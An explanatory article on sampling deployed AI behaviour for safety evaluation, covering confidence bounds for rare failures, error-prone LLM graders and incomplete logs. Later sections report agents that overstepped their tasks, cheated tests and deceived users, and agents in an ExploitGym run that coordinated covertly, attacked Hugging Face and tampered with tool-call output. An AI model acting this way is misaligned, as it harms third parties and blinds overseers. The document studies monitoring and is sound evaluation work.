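# Sampling Deployed AI Behaviour for Safety Evaluation When the Population Has No Limit

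## What is sampled, and why AI behaviour is hard to sample

Companies that run AI systems keep records of the questions people type, the answers the systems give, and the commands AI agents run on people's computers. Evaluators inside and outside these companies read some of these records to judge how safely a system behaves, but they cannot read them all. *TraceDance* (2026), which presents a tool that builds tests from such records, says that reviewing every session is too expensive, whether a person or a language model does the reading. Evaluators therefore have to choose which records to read, and that choice determines what they can conclude about the system. Survey statisticians have studied this kind of choice for about a century, and much, but not all, of what they know applies to AI.

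Take one case. An evaluator may read 10,000 records from a system that handles a billion requests a day. What may she conclude?

### The terms

A *trace* is the record of one piece of AI behaviour, including the inputs, the outputs, the system's calls to outside tools such as a browser or a command line, and, if the company keeps it, the model's written reasoning before it answered. The *population* is all the behaviour that a claim is about. For a claim about last Tuesday, the population is a billion traces that already exist. For the claim that the system is safe to leave running, the population includes behaviour that has not happened yet and has no fixed end.

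The *sampling frame* is the set of records the evaluator can draw from, and it is often much smaller than the population. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew on de-identified ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employees' own traffic, enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything that came through the API or the coding product Codex. They note that their rates best represent this filtered traffic. An evaluator with a frame like this learns about ordinary chats but nothing directly about coding agents, however many traces she reads.

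The *inclusion probability* is the chance that a given trace enters the sample. If an evaluator draws 10,000 traces from a frame of a billion and gives each the same chance, that chance is one in 100,000. Other designs deliberately make the chances unequal. This doesn't bias an estimate as long as the evaluator knows the chances, corrects for them, and gives every trace in the frame a chance above zero.

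Three more terms describe the failures themselves. *Prevalence* is the share of traces in a stated population that show a given failure, say a coding assistant's claim to have run a test that it never ran. *Severity* is the harm that one such failure does. *Exposure* is the number of occasions for failure over a stated period, here a billion a day. If the prevalence is one in a thousand, the system produces a million of these false claims daily, and the evaluator should expect about ten in her sample. The quantities multiply:

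expected harm per day = exposure × prevalence × average severity

The server's counters measure exposure directly, and a sample can provide an estimate of prevalence. Average severity is much harder to estimate because a few failures missing from the sample may account for most of it.

### Recorded traces and the process behind them

The evaluator's question could mean either how many of Tuesday's billion traces contain a false claim or how often the system makes false claims in general.

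The statistician W. Edwards Deming called these two kinds of study enumerative and analytic in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975). An enumerative study estimates how many units in a frame belong to some class, and his example is setting a fair price for an inventory. An analytic study gives a basis for acting on the process that will make the future product, as when a grower compares varieties of wheat. The grower cares much more about next year's harvest than about the plots in the trial.

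AI evaluators face the same choice with test questions. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US standards institute NIST (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. NIST warns that the two can differ, and that estimates of the second need wider error margins because the benchmark contains only a selection of those questions.

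Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, write the relation as a sum. In the terms of the example:

(estimate − long-run rate) = (estimate − rate in the recorded traces) + (rate in the recorded traces − long-run rate)

The left-hand bracket is the error that matters to someone deciding whether to keep the system running. The first bracket on the right is there because the evaluator read 10,000 traces instead of a billion, and reading the rest would remove it. The second bracket would remain, because Tuesday's billion traces are only one batch of what the process can produce. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) describes the same thing as two draws. Chance first produces the finite population, then the sampling design picks from it, and an evaluator controls only the second draw.

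### Why the size of the population hardly matters

A random sample of 10,000 can be large enough to study a population of a billion. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) uses an old comparison between random selection and stirring soup. If the soup is well stirred, a cook needs only one spoonful to judge the flavour, whatever the size of the pot.

The formula shows why. Let n be the number of traces in the sample, N the number in the frame and p the prevalence. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the sample's rate and the true one, is very nearly

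√[ (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / n ]

The frame size N affects the standard error only through the factor 1 − n/N, which corrects for having read n traces from a finite frame. With 10,000 traces read and a prevalence of 100 per 100,000, the standard error is 30.0 per 100,000 for a frame of 100,000 traces, 31.4 for a frame of a million, and 31.6 for a frame of a billion. As N grows without limit, the factor approaches 1 and the standard error stays at about 31.6. When the sample is a small part of the frame, halving the standard error takes about four times as many traces.

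An evaluator can make a useful estimate even when the population has no limit. If she finds ten false claims in 10,000 random traces, the day's prevalence is probably about 100 per 100,000, give or take roughly a third.

The accuracy of a sample depends heavily on how its traces are selected. Meng proves that the error of any sample average, random or not, equals the product of three terms: the correlation between a trace's being in the sample and its showing the failure, the square root of (N − n)/n, where N is the population size and n the sample size, and the standard deviation of what is being measured. Random selection keeps the correlation close to zero, and closer still in larger populations. If the 10,000 traces instead come from users who pressed a feedback button, and failing traces are twice as likely as others to arrive that way, the sample shows twice the true prevalence. In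 a population of a billion, the correlation behind this doubling is only about 0.0001, which most analysts would treat as zero. A negative correlation of the same size, meaning that failing traces tend to stay out, would leave a sample of 10,000 from that population with almost no failures. In a population of a million, a correlation of this size would shift the estimate by only about 3 per 100,000. For a given correlation, the error measured in standard errors of a true random sample grows with the square root of N.

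The second bracket in the sum is the gap between Tuesday's rate and the long-run rate. For this step, Wu and colleagues make the usual assumption that every unit comes independently from one fixed distribution. With a billion traces, the gap's standard error is then only about 0.1 per 100,000, compared with 31.6 for the sampling error. But for AI traces, the assumption means that Wednesday's traces must come from the same distribution as Tuesday's. If they don't, we can't use that standard error to judge the size of the gap.

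### What does stand in the way

The most obvious difficulty is that harmful behaviour can be rare. Suppose one trace in a million shows an agent deleting data it had no permission to touch. At a billion traces a day, that is a thousand deletions daily, which any operator would want to know about. Yet a random sample of 10,000 traces will contain none of them 99 times in 100, and an evaluator would have to read ten million traces to expect even ten. Finding none in 10,000 traces does put an upper limit on the rate, but that limit is far above one in a million, so the evaluator cannot distinguish a system with a thousand deletions a day from one with none.

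The harm a single trace can do has no upper limit known beforehand, whereas the book value of an invoice limits how far a bookkeeper can have overstated it. Volume is therefore a poor guide to risk. Suppose a chat service produces a billion traces a day, and one in a thousand contains a minor error that does one unit of harm. The service does a million units of harm a day. Suppose also that an internal agent with permission to alter production code and security settings produces 2,000 traces a day. If it fails once in a million traces, or roughly once in 500 days, and each failure does a billion units of harm, its expected harm is two million units a day. That is twice the harm of the chat service, from a deployment that supplies one trace in 500,000. An evaluator who pools the two and draws 10,000 traces at random will most likely draw none from the agent. These figures are invented, and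 an evaluator would not know beforehand whether the billion should be a thousand or a trillion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine internal deployments too, since a model can do harm without ever reaching an outside customer. For some failures, the rate hardly matters. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue of risks for auditors, holds that in regulated settings a single demonstrated leak of identifying personal data may call for a higher severity rating whatever its frequency.

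The population also changes while the evaluator is reading. Developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users find new things to do with it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and that a change as small as switching off a safety feature can have large consequences. Random selection does not solve this problem, because its guarantees cover only the frame from which the evaluator drew, and tomorrow's traces had an inclusion probability of zero. The Deming Institute's *Enumerative and Analytic Studies* accordingly restricts enumerative methods to an unchanging situation or a snapshot of one moment. How well a snapshot represents next month's behaviour depends on drift, the change over time in the model, its users, its tools or its tasks, and a larger sample from last month cannot show how much drift will occur.

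### Three purposes of sampling

People sample AI behaviour to estimate how often a failure occurs, to find failures, or to support a claim that a system is safe. These purposes are easy to confuse because each involves reading traces and counting the findings. But as Meng says of data in general, a dataset can be excellent for one purpose "but useless for another".

To estimate a rate, an evaluator needs a stated population and known inclusion probabilities, but she doesn't need to find anything interesting. Most of the traces she reads will be dull, and her sample has to include them because they count toward the denominator.

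Finding failures, by contrast, means looking where trouble is likely. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests checking, among other places, runs that hit tool errors, runs that nearly reached their message limit, and successful runs with suspiciously few steps, which may mean that the model found an unintended shortcut. Such hints are more useful when failures are rarer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking that people still understand research done with AI, would let auditors select work at random, by automated warning signs, or by a mix of both. It describes the warning signs as important for early detection when failure rates are low.

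Suppose an evaluator spends her whole budget on the 10,000 most suspicious traces of the day and finds 300 failures. She has learned that the day held at least 300 failures, but she can't conclude that the system fails 3% of the time, because the other traces had no chance of selection. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst thing an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst harm the system could do. A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret, because the failures may be absent or the searcher may have looked in the wrong places.

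A failure rate from a sample is not enough to support a safety claim. The claim usually concerns the future, covers failures of very different severity, and has to persuade somebody who is about to make a decision. The rate can be one premise in the argument, but others are needed to establish which population it describes, why the coming months will resemble that population, and how much harm might come from failures too rare to appear in the sample. *ASSERT* (2026), which presents a method for auditing generative AI through generated test cases, states that its reported rate holds for the transcripts its own test design produces. Anyone who wants to extend the result to deployment traffic must name that target and supply an argument connecting the two. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which deals with statistical certificates for rare large losses, adds that even a valid certificate holds only for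 the stated population, outcome, loss and assumptions, and does not by itself justify deployment. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written out such arguments in full, in documents called safety cases. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors review developers' own safety cases alongside the raw test results.

An evaluator who wants both to estimate the failure rate and to find new failures can split her 10,000 traces, choosing half at random and half because they look suspicious. She then has to count the failures in each half separately, because combining the counts would bias the estimate of the failure rate that the random half is meant to provide.

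## Counting failures in a random sample

A random sample with no failures in it still puts an upper limit on the prevalence, and a short calculation gives that limit.

### When the sample is clean

If the prevalence is p, a random trace is free of the failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent traces are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. (Traces from the same user or task tend to resemble each other, in which case n overstates the evidence.) The higher the prevalence, the smaller the chance of a clean sample. The evaluator looks for the prevalence at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

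(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this value the 95% *upper confidence bound*. In the long run, no more than 5% of such bounds will fall below the true rate.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound for a large sample is very nearly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, and gave it for samples of more than 30 patients. At n = 30 the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%. The 3 is for 95% confidence, and 99% confidence requires 4.6 instead.

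| Clean traces read | Exact bound, per million | 3/n, per million | Failures a day the bound allows, at a billion traces a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,991 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 299.5 | 300 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 29.96 | 30 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 2.996 | 3 | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 0.2996 | 0.3 | 300 |
| 100 million | 0.02996 | 0.03 | 30 |

A sample of one million traces with no failures therefore puts an upper bound of 3 per million on the failure rate. At a billion traces a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures a day, though the true number may be zero.

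A failure that occurs once in 10 million traces, or 100 times a day, has about a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once among a million random traces: 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000. To bound the rate at one in 10 million, the evaluator needs about 30 million traces without the failure.

Even a sample of 30 million may not be enough in practice, because the system has to get through all of it without a failure. If its true failure rate is exactly one in 10 million, it will do so only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance, its true rate must be about one in 285 million, nearly thirty times lower than the rate its developer wants to claim.

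### When some failures turn up

When she finds k failures, the evaluator can use the same reasoning with the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. For a 95% interval, she takes as the upper limit the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. This is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. If she only wants an upper bound, she can put the whole 5% on that side. For a sample of one million traces the results are:

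| Failures found | 95% upper bound, per million | 95% interval, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

The intervals are lopsided because a rate cannot fall below zero. For the ten false claims in 10,000 traces from the earlier example, the estimate is 100 per 100,000 and the exact interval runs from 48 to 184. An evaluator who took two standard errors either side of the estimate would get about 37 to 163, which is too low at both ends.

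She also has to fix n before she starts. If she keeps reading until she has a clean run of a million traces, she will eventually get one even from a system that fails often, so the bound will not be valid.

### Why testing alone could not show very low rates

Software engineers encountered this arithmetic long before anyone sampled chatbot traffic. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a requirement, often quoted for civil airliners, that catastrophic failure conditions occur less than once per billion hours of operation. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, that means roughly a one-in-ten chance of one such failure.

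They asked how much failure-free running would justify a figure like this. Their method is Bayesian, meaning that it combines an observer's starting belief with the test record to give a probability for what happens next. For an observer who starts from ignorance, the probability that a program runs another t hours without failure, after t₀ clean hours, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will be clean. An observer must already have seen a billion clean hours to have an even chance of a billion more. Likewise, after a million clean traces, there is an even chance that the next million will be clean, but only about one chance in a thousand that the next billion will be, which is one day's traffic on the service in the example.

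In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing a single copy should expect to wait 10 billion hours, or over a million years, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they should still expect to wait 114 years.

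Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did a similar calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Kalra and Paddock present this as a minimum because it assumes the cars perform perfectly. If the cars cause deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would require driving until about 96 deaths have occurred. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

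These arguments assume that the failure rate stays constant and that the tests resemble real use. Strigini restated the first assumption in a mailing-list discussion of the self-driving study, which Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*: the calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. He also agreed with the study's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is the record of driving without accidents. An observer with strong evidence from elsewhere could start from a more favourable belief, though Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software developers usually had such evidence.

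When engineers repair a system after each failure, its past record may understate its present reliability, but the gains from repair diminish. Littlewood and Strigini found this in test data from a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time, and testing up to then had taken 22 times that long. After the 130th, the estimate was 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. Frequent faults show up and get repaired first, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to become confident that it hadn't except to run the repaired system for a long time.

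A chat service that produces a billion traces a day produces 30 million in about 43 minutes, so the evaluator doesn't have to wait years for the system to run. Butler and Finelli considered a similar case. They calculated that a system that receives one input a month could meet their standard after 16 days of testing if engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. But they added that someone must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. At one minute per trace, reading 30 million traces would take 250 people about a year.

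The old problem is unchanged for the internal agent that produces 2,000 traces a day. It would take 41 years to produce 30 million traces, and its developers would replace it long before then.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Evaluators who want to examine millions of traces therefore use a language model, the *grader*, to check each one for the failure. Graders make mistakes, and when failures are rare, even a small error rate can make the count badly wrong.

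Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Its *sensitivity* is the share of failing traces that it flags. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of clean traces that it flags wrongly. (Many papers give the *specificity* instead, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate.) Take a true rate of 1 in 100,000, and a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a million traces, the evaluator can expect:

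| | Failing traces | Clean traces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Grader passes | 1 | 998,990 | 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The grader flags 1,009 traces per million, about a hundred times the true failure rate, and fewer than one in a hundred of them is a real failure. It would flag about 1,000 on a system that never failed. The number of false alarms also varies by chance from one sample of a million to the next, typically by about 32 in either direction, so the nine real failures can't be distinguished from that variation in the total.

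There is a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let f be the share of traces that the grader flags, s its sensitivity and a its false-positive rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the relation between these quantities and the true rate p:

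f = s × p + a × (1 − p)

p = (f − a) / (s − a)

The second line follows from the first as long as s and a differ. If they are equal, the grader flags failing and clean traces at the same rate, so its flags carry no information. With the exact values from the example, the formula returns the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

The evaluator has to estimate s and a by comparing the grader's labels with human labels on a smaller set of traces. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this procedure for AI graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and provide a confidence interval for the result. The procedure can work well when neither outcome is rare. In their example, the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If it marks 30% of all answers as correct, about 200 human-labelled answers are enough to narrow the interval for the true accuracy to less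 than ten percentage points.

Rare failures are much harder. In the notation used here, the variance that Lee and colleagues derive for the corrected rate is

[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − a)²

where n is the number of traces that the grader labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean and failing traces in the human-labelled set. The first term comes from the grader's sample, the second from uncertainty about the false-positive rate and the third from uncertainty about the sensitivity. When p is tiny, multiplying by p² makes the third term negligible, while (1 − p)² leaves the second almost untouched. Almost everything then depends on how well the evaluator knows the false-positive rate.

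With a million graded traces and 10,000 human-labelled clean ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 350 per million, when the true rate is 10 per million. The evaluator should expect ten false alarms among her 10,000 clean traces. If she sees nine, she will estimate the false-positive rate at 0.09% and the corrected rate at 121 per million, about twelve times the true rate. If she sees eleven, the corrected rate is minus 101 per million, which she would have to report as zero. To reduce the standard error to 5 per million, she would need about 49 million human-labelled clean traces, and with that many labels she would not need the grader.

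Even if the evaluator knew the false-positive rate exactly, the first term alone would give a standard error of 35 per million, compared with about 3 per million for a million perfectly labelled traces. Because of the grader's false alarms, the evaluator would need about 125 times as many traces to match that precision.

Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the human labels unequally between the two classes, after a small pilot study, to get the shortest interval. For the grader in this example, the best split under their variance formula is roughly 10,500 clean traces for every failing one. For this estimate, human readers should therefore spend nearly all their time on clean traces rather than failures.

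### Other ways to use a small human-labelled set

Statisticians have proposed estimators that make better use of the same labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares the Rogan-Gladen correction with a method called PPI++, short for prediction-powered inference. PPI++ starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled set and adjusts it according to how the grader's flag rate there differs from its flag rate in the large sample:

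estimate = human rate + λ × (grader's rate in the large sample − grader's rate in the human-labelled set)

The number λ controls how much weight the grader gets, and it is chosen to make the variance small. Fiedler finds that PPI++ degrades more gently than Rogan-Gladen as graders get worse, but that doesn't help much here. With the example's grader and the best λ, even unlimited grader labels would bring the variance less than 1% below that of the human-only estimate. The grader would get almost no weight, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on 10,000 human labels, which nine times in ten contain no failure.

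Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate together with the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate, choosing the combination that best fits both sets of labels. They require the two grader rates to stay within ranges that the human-labelled set makes plausible. These limits prevent absurd estimates when human labels are scarce, but they introduce some bias if a range is wrong. In their tests, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all traces alike. A version that groups traces by the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best rival, with the largest gains where labels were fewest.

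Those gains are useful when failures are fairly common, but they are far too small for the example. With the 75% intervals that Shen and colleagues recommend, ten false alarms in 10,000 clean traces would give a plausible range of about 0.07% to 0.15% for the false-positive rate. That range is more than 700 per million wide, and the evaluator is looking for failures that occur at a rate of 10 per million.

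All these methods depend on the human-labelled set being relevant to the traces in question. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, used the Rogan-Gladen correction to estimate how often two reviewers raise similar points. On labelled examples, its grader recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The grader then labelled 65,704 pairs. The paper's confidence intervals account for chance errors in those two rates, but they cannot account for differences in the rates between kinds of pairs. The labelled examples included no pairs of two human reviews, and the paper calls the assumption that the error rates carry over to such pairs "plausible but untested".

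Fiedler shows that this assumption can fail badly when evaluators compare two models. He uses Youden's J, which equals s − a, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions from a standard benchmark, the model Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when it graded one model's answers and 0.38 when it graded another's. Applying the grader's error rates for one model to both can make the worse model look better, with a confidence interval that makes the result look conclusive. In one of Fiedler's simulations, this shared correction did worse than no correction. He recommends checking both J and its difference between models before trusting a corrected result.

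A high J is not enough when failures are rare. The grader in the example has a J of 0.899, well above any that Fiedler reports for these biology questions, yet its corrected estimate is useless. J gives equal weight to the two error rates, although the example has 100,000 clean traces for each failing one. It is more useful to compare the false-positive rate with the failure rate the evaluator hopes to measure. Small changes between model versions can also distort the estimate. If an update changes only the style of a system's answers but raises the false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.11%, an evaluator who reuses the old correction will overcount failures by about 110 per million traces.

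Human labels can also be uncertain, because people may disagree about what counts as a failure. Lee and colleagues assume that humans agree or settle their disagreements by a set procedure. The deception audit in *ASSERT* gives an idea of how much this could matter. Three AI graders applied the same written criteria to the same 120 transcripts and rated between 80% and 95% of them compliant. Two graders whose rates differed by only two percentage points flagged 36 transcripts between them, but only 10 were flagged by both. One objected more to mild concessions under pressure from the user, and the other to literal factual errors. When one of the graders was run five times on the same transcripts, its rate stayed between 81% and 83%, so an evaluator could easily mistake its consistency for accuracy.

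### Reading the flagged traces again

The easiest way to deal with false alarms is to have someone read every flagged trace. In the example, that means reading 1,009 traces instead of a million. A careful reader would discard the 1,000 false alarms and confirm the nine failures, giving a rate of 9 per million, close to the true 10. The evaluator would no longer need to estimate the false-positive rate.

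The second reader has to be very accurate too. Wrongly confirming just 1% of the false alarms would add ten false failures to the nine real ones. A second AI model may do worse than its average error rate suggests, because it has to judge the traces that the first misjudged. Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one program makes a failure by another more likely. Similarly, the same traces may well be hard for both graders.

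Second review also doesn't recover the failures that the grader passed. An evaluator who knows the grader's sensitivity can correct for them by dividing the estimated failure rate by it. At a sensitivity of 90%, nine confirmed failures in a million traces give an estimate of 10 per million. The same correction raises the upper bound from 15.7 per million to about 17. If second review had confirmed no failures, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 3.3 per million instead of 3.

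But the grader's sensitivity is difficult to measure for a rare failure. A random set of 10,000 human-labelled traces will most likely contain no failures to test the grader on. The evaluator can't use the failures the grader found either, since it flagged all of those. She can write artificial failures and count how many the grader catches, but real ones may be subtler. If it catches 90% of the artificial failures and only 10% of the real ones, nine confirmed failures correspond to a true rate of 90 per million, but she would estimate 10.

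She could avoid relying on the sensitivity by having people read a random sample of the traces that the grader passed. If they read 10,000 and found no failures, the upper limit on the rate of missed failures would be 300 per million. Adding the confirmed failures brings the overall limit to a little over 300 per million, slightly worse than if she had ignored the grader and had people read 10,000 random traces. The grader still found nine real failures, whereas 10,000 random traces would probably have contained none. She has to trust the sensitivity figure to lower the limit from about 300 per million to 17.

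## Which records can be drawn, and what counts as one observation

The bounds in the last section cover only the records an evaluator could have drawn, and they treat each record as an independent observation. But some behaviour leaves no record she can draw. The records she does draw often come in groups, such as the steps of one agent's run, and members of a group tend to fail together.

### Behaviour outside the frame

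Some traffic can't be sampled because a user may have opted out, or a business customer's contract may forbid the provider to read its data. OpenAI excluded enterprise accounts from its replay study. Companies also delete logs after a time, and some never keep the model's reasoning text. Other activity never reaches the monitoring system. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, reviewed OpenAI's monitoring and reported in October 2026 that some agent actions could go unmonitored.

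How much this matters depends on the missing share, u, and on how often the missing traces fail:

overall rate = (1 − u) × rate inside the frame + u × rate outside it

Suppose the company logs 99% of its traffic, and the logged traces fail 10 times per million. If the unlogged 1% fails equally often, the logged rate matches the overall rate. But if the unlogged traces fail once in a hundred, the overall rate is about 110 per million, and an evaluator who reads only logged traces will still estimate 10 per million, however many she reads.

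If she knows nothing about the unlogged 1%, she has to allow that all of it may fail. Even a billion clean traces from the logs would then leave an upper limit of just over 10,000 per million. To reach a limit of 3 per million without assumptions about the missing traffic, she would need a frame that leaves out fewer than 3 traces in a million. It may be easier to get some evidence about the missing traffic. For example, a company could ask a few business customers to grade random samples of their own traffic and report only the counts.

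### Checking whether the records are complete

An outside auditor has a further problem, because the company decides which records to hand over and may leave some out. Financial auditors call this a question of completeness, meaning whether the records include everything they should. Random sampling from the supplied records can't answer it, because it can't draw a missing record.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible. They also note that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. For now, an auditor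 has to rely partly on the company's word that the records are complete.

She can still test it if the same behaviour left traces in two places. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. Many went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the episode from transcripts of the agents' runs and a copy of this message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files.

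OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to a transcript in the set. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 attack messages and traced 25% of them, which suggested that, allowing for missed matches, the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

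OpenAI next ran a simple search for every ExploitGym run that had accessed the board, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a fresh sample of 100 messages, the investigators' AI assistants traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a probable author, but could not trace the last one. By the binomial calculation in the last section, one miss in 100 gives a 95% upper bound of 4.7% on the share of messages from agents outside the set. This is consistent with METR's conclusion that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

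The transcripts were still incomplete, because some ended early and others lost steps when an agent's container, the sealed environment in which it ran, reverted to an earlier state. METR therefore believes they record only a little over 90% of what happened on the board. The test also could not reveal agents that never wrote on the board, and the investigators found that some agents had also passed files through other services. OpenAI had limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar message boards that agents had used in training since May.

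At least 96 of the surviving transcripts contain tool calls that agents had tampered with, so they show output that the visible command did not produce. METR did not learn that agents had succeeded at this until its third visit, when it had the fuller set of transcripts. The cases it found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An evaluator who draws such a transcript at random may grade it correctly on what she can see and still be wrong about what the agent did.

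### Lists of incidents

People often want to estimate a failure rate from a list of known incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which it published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot assessment.

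Of the 44 cases, 18 come from METR's own tests of models' abilities. METR had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it chose the ones that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 come from public documents, which METR had an AI agent search, and two come from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and public cases described in too little detail.

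The number of cases on a list like this depends on four things:

incidents listed = runs × prevalence × chance of being noticed × chance of reaching the list

The list gives the number of public cases, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of runs and the share of failures that reached the list. Thirteen of the public cases involve Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. If they came from 100,000 runs and every failure reached the list, the rate would be 130 per million runs. If they came from 100 million runs, it would be 0.13 per million. If only one failure in ten reached the list, both rates would be ten times higher. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. Anthropic's own published reports supply 21 of the 24 public cases and an OpenAI blog post supplies the other three, a difference that may reflect what the two companies publish more than how their models behave.

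The same selection affects the most reassuring finding. No agent in the 44 cases took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But an agent that did erase the evidence would have been much less likely to be on the list. METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

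The list is good evidence that agents do these things at all. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. An evaluator could estimate a rate only if people had searched every run, or a random sample of runs, with a method of known sensitivity, and she knew how many runs they had searched.

### Adding more test conversations

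Evaluators who cannot get enough real records can instead generate as many test conversations as they can pay for. In *ASSERT*'s deception audit, an AI model played the user, and the main grader judged 82% of the 120 conversations free of deception. When a different model played the user, the figure rose above 90%.

A score of 82% on 120 conversations has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. With 12,000 conversations it would fall to 0.35 points, but the difference between the two simulated users would remain. The extra conversations would only show more precisely how the system behaves with one of them, and real users may resemble neither. *ASSERT* points out that a situation the generator never writes cannot affect the result. A system may also score higher only because the simulated user gave it fewer chances to go wrong.

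### What can make up for missing data

An auditor who can't get more records might be able to compensate with more access to the model or more compute. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far access, data and compute can replace each other in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks, called probes, to perform audit tasks, and varied how much data each probe had, how much access it had to the model under audit, and how large it was. They use "data" to mean answers to queries or transcripts from a benchmark, so the results don't directly cover deployment logs.

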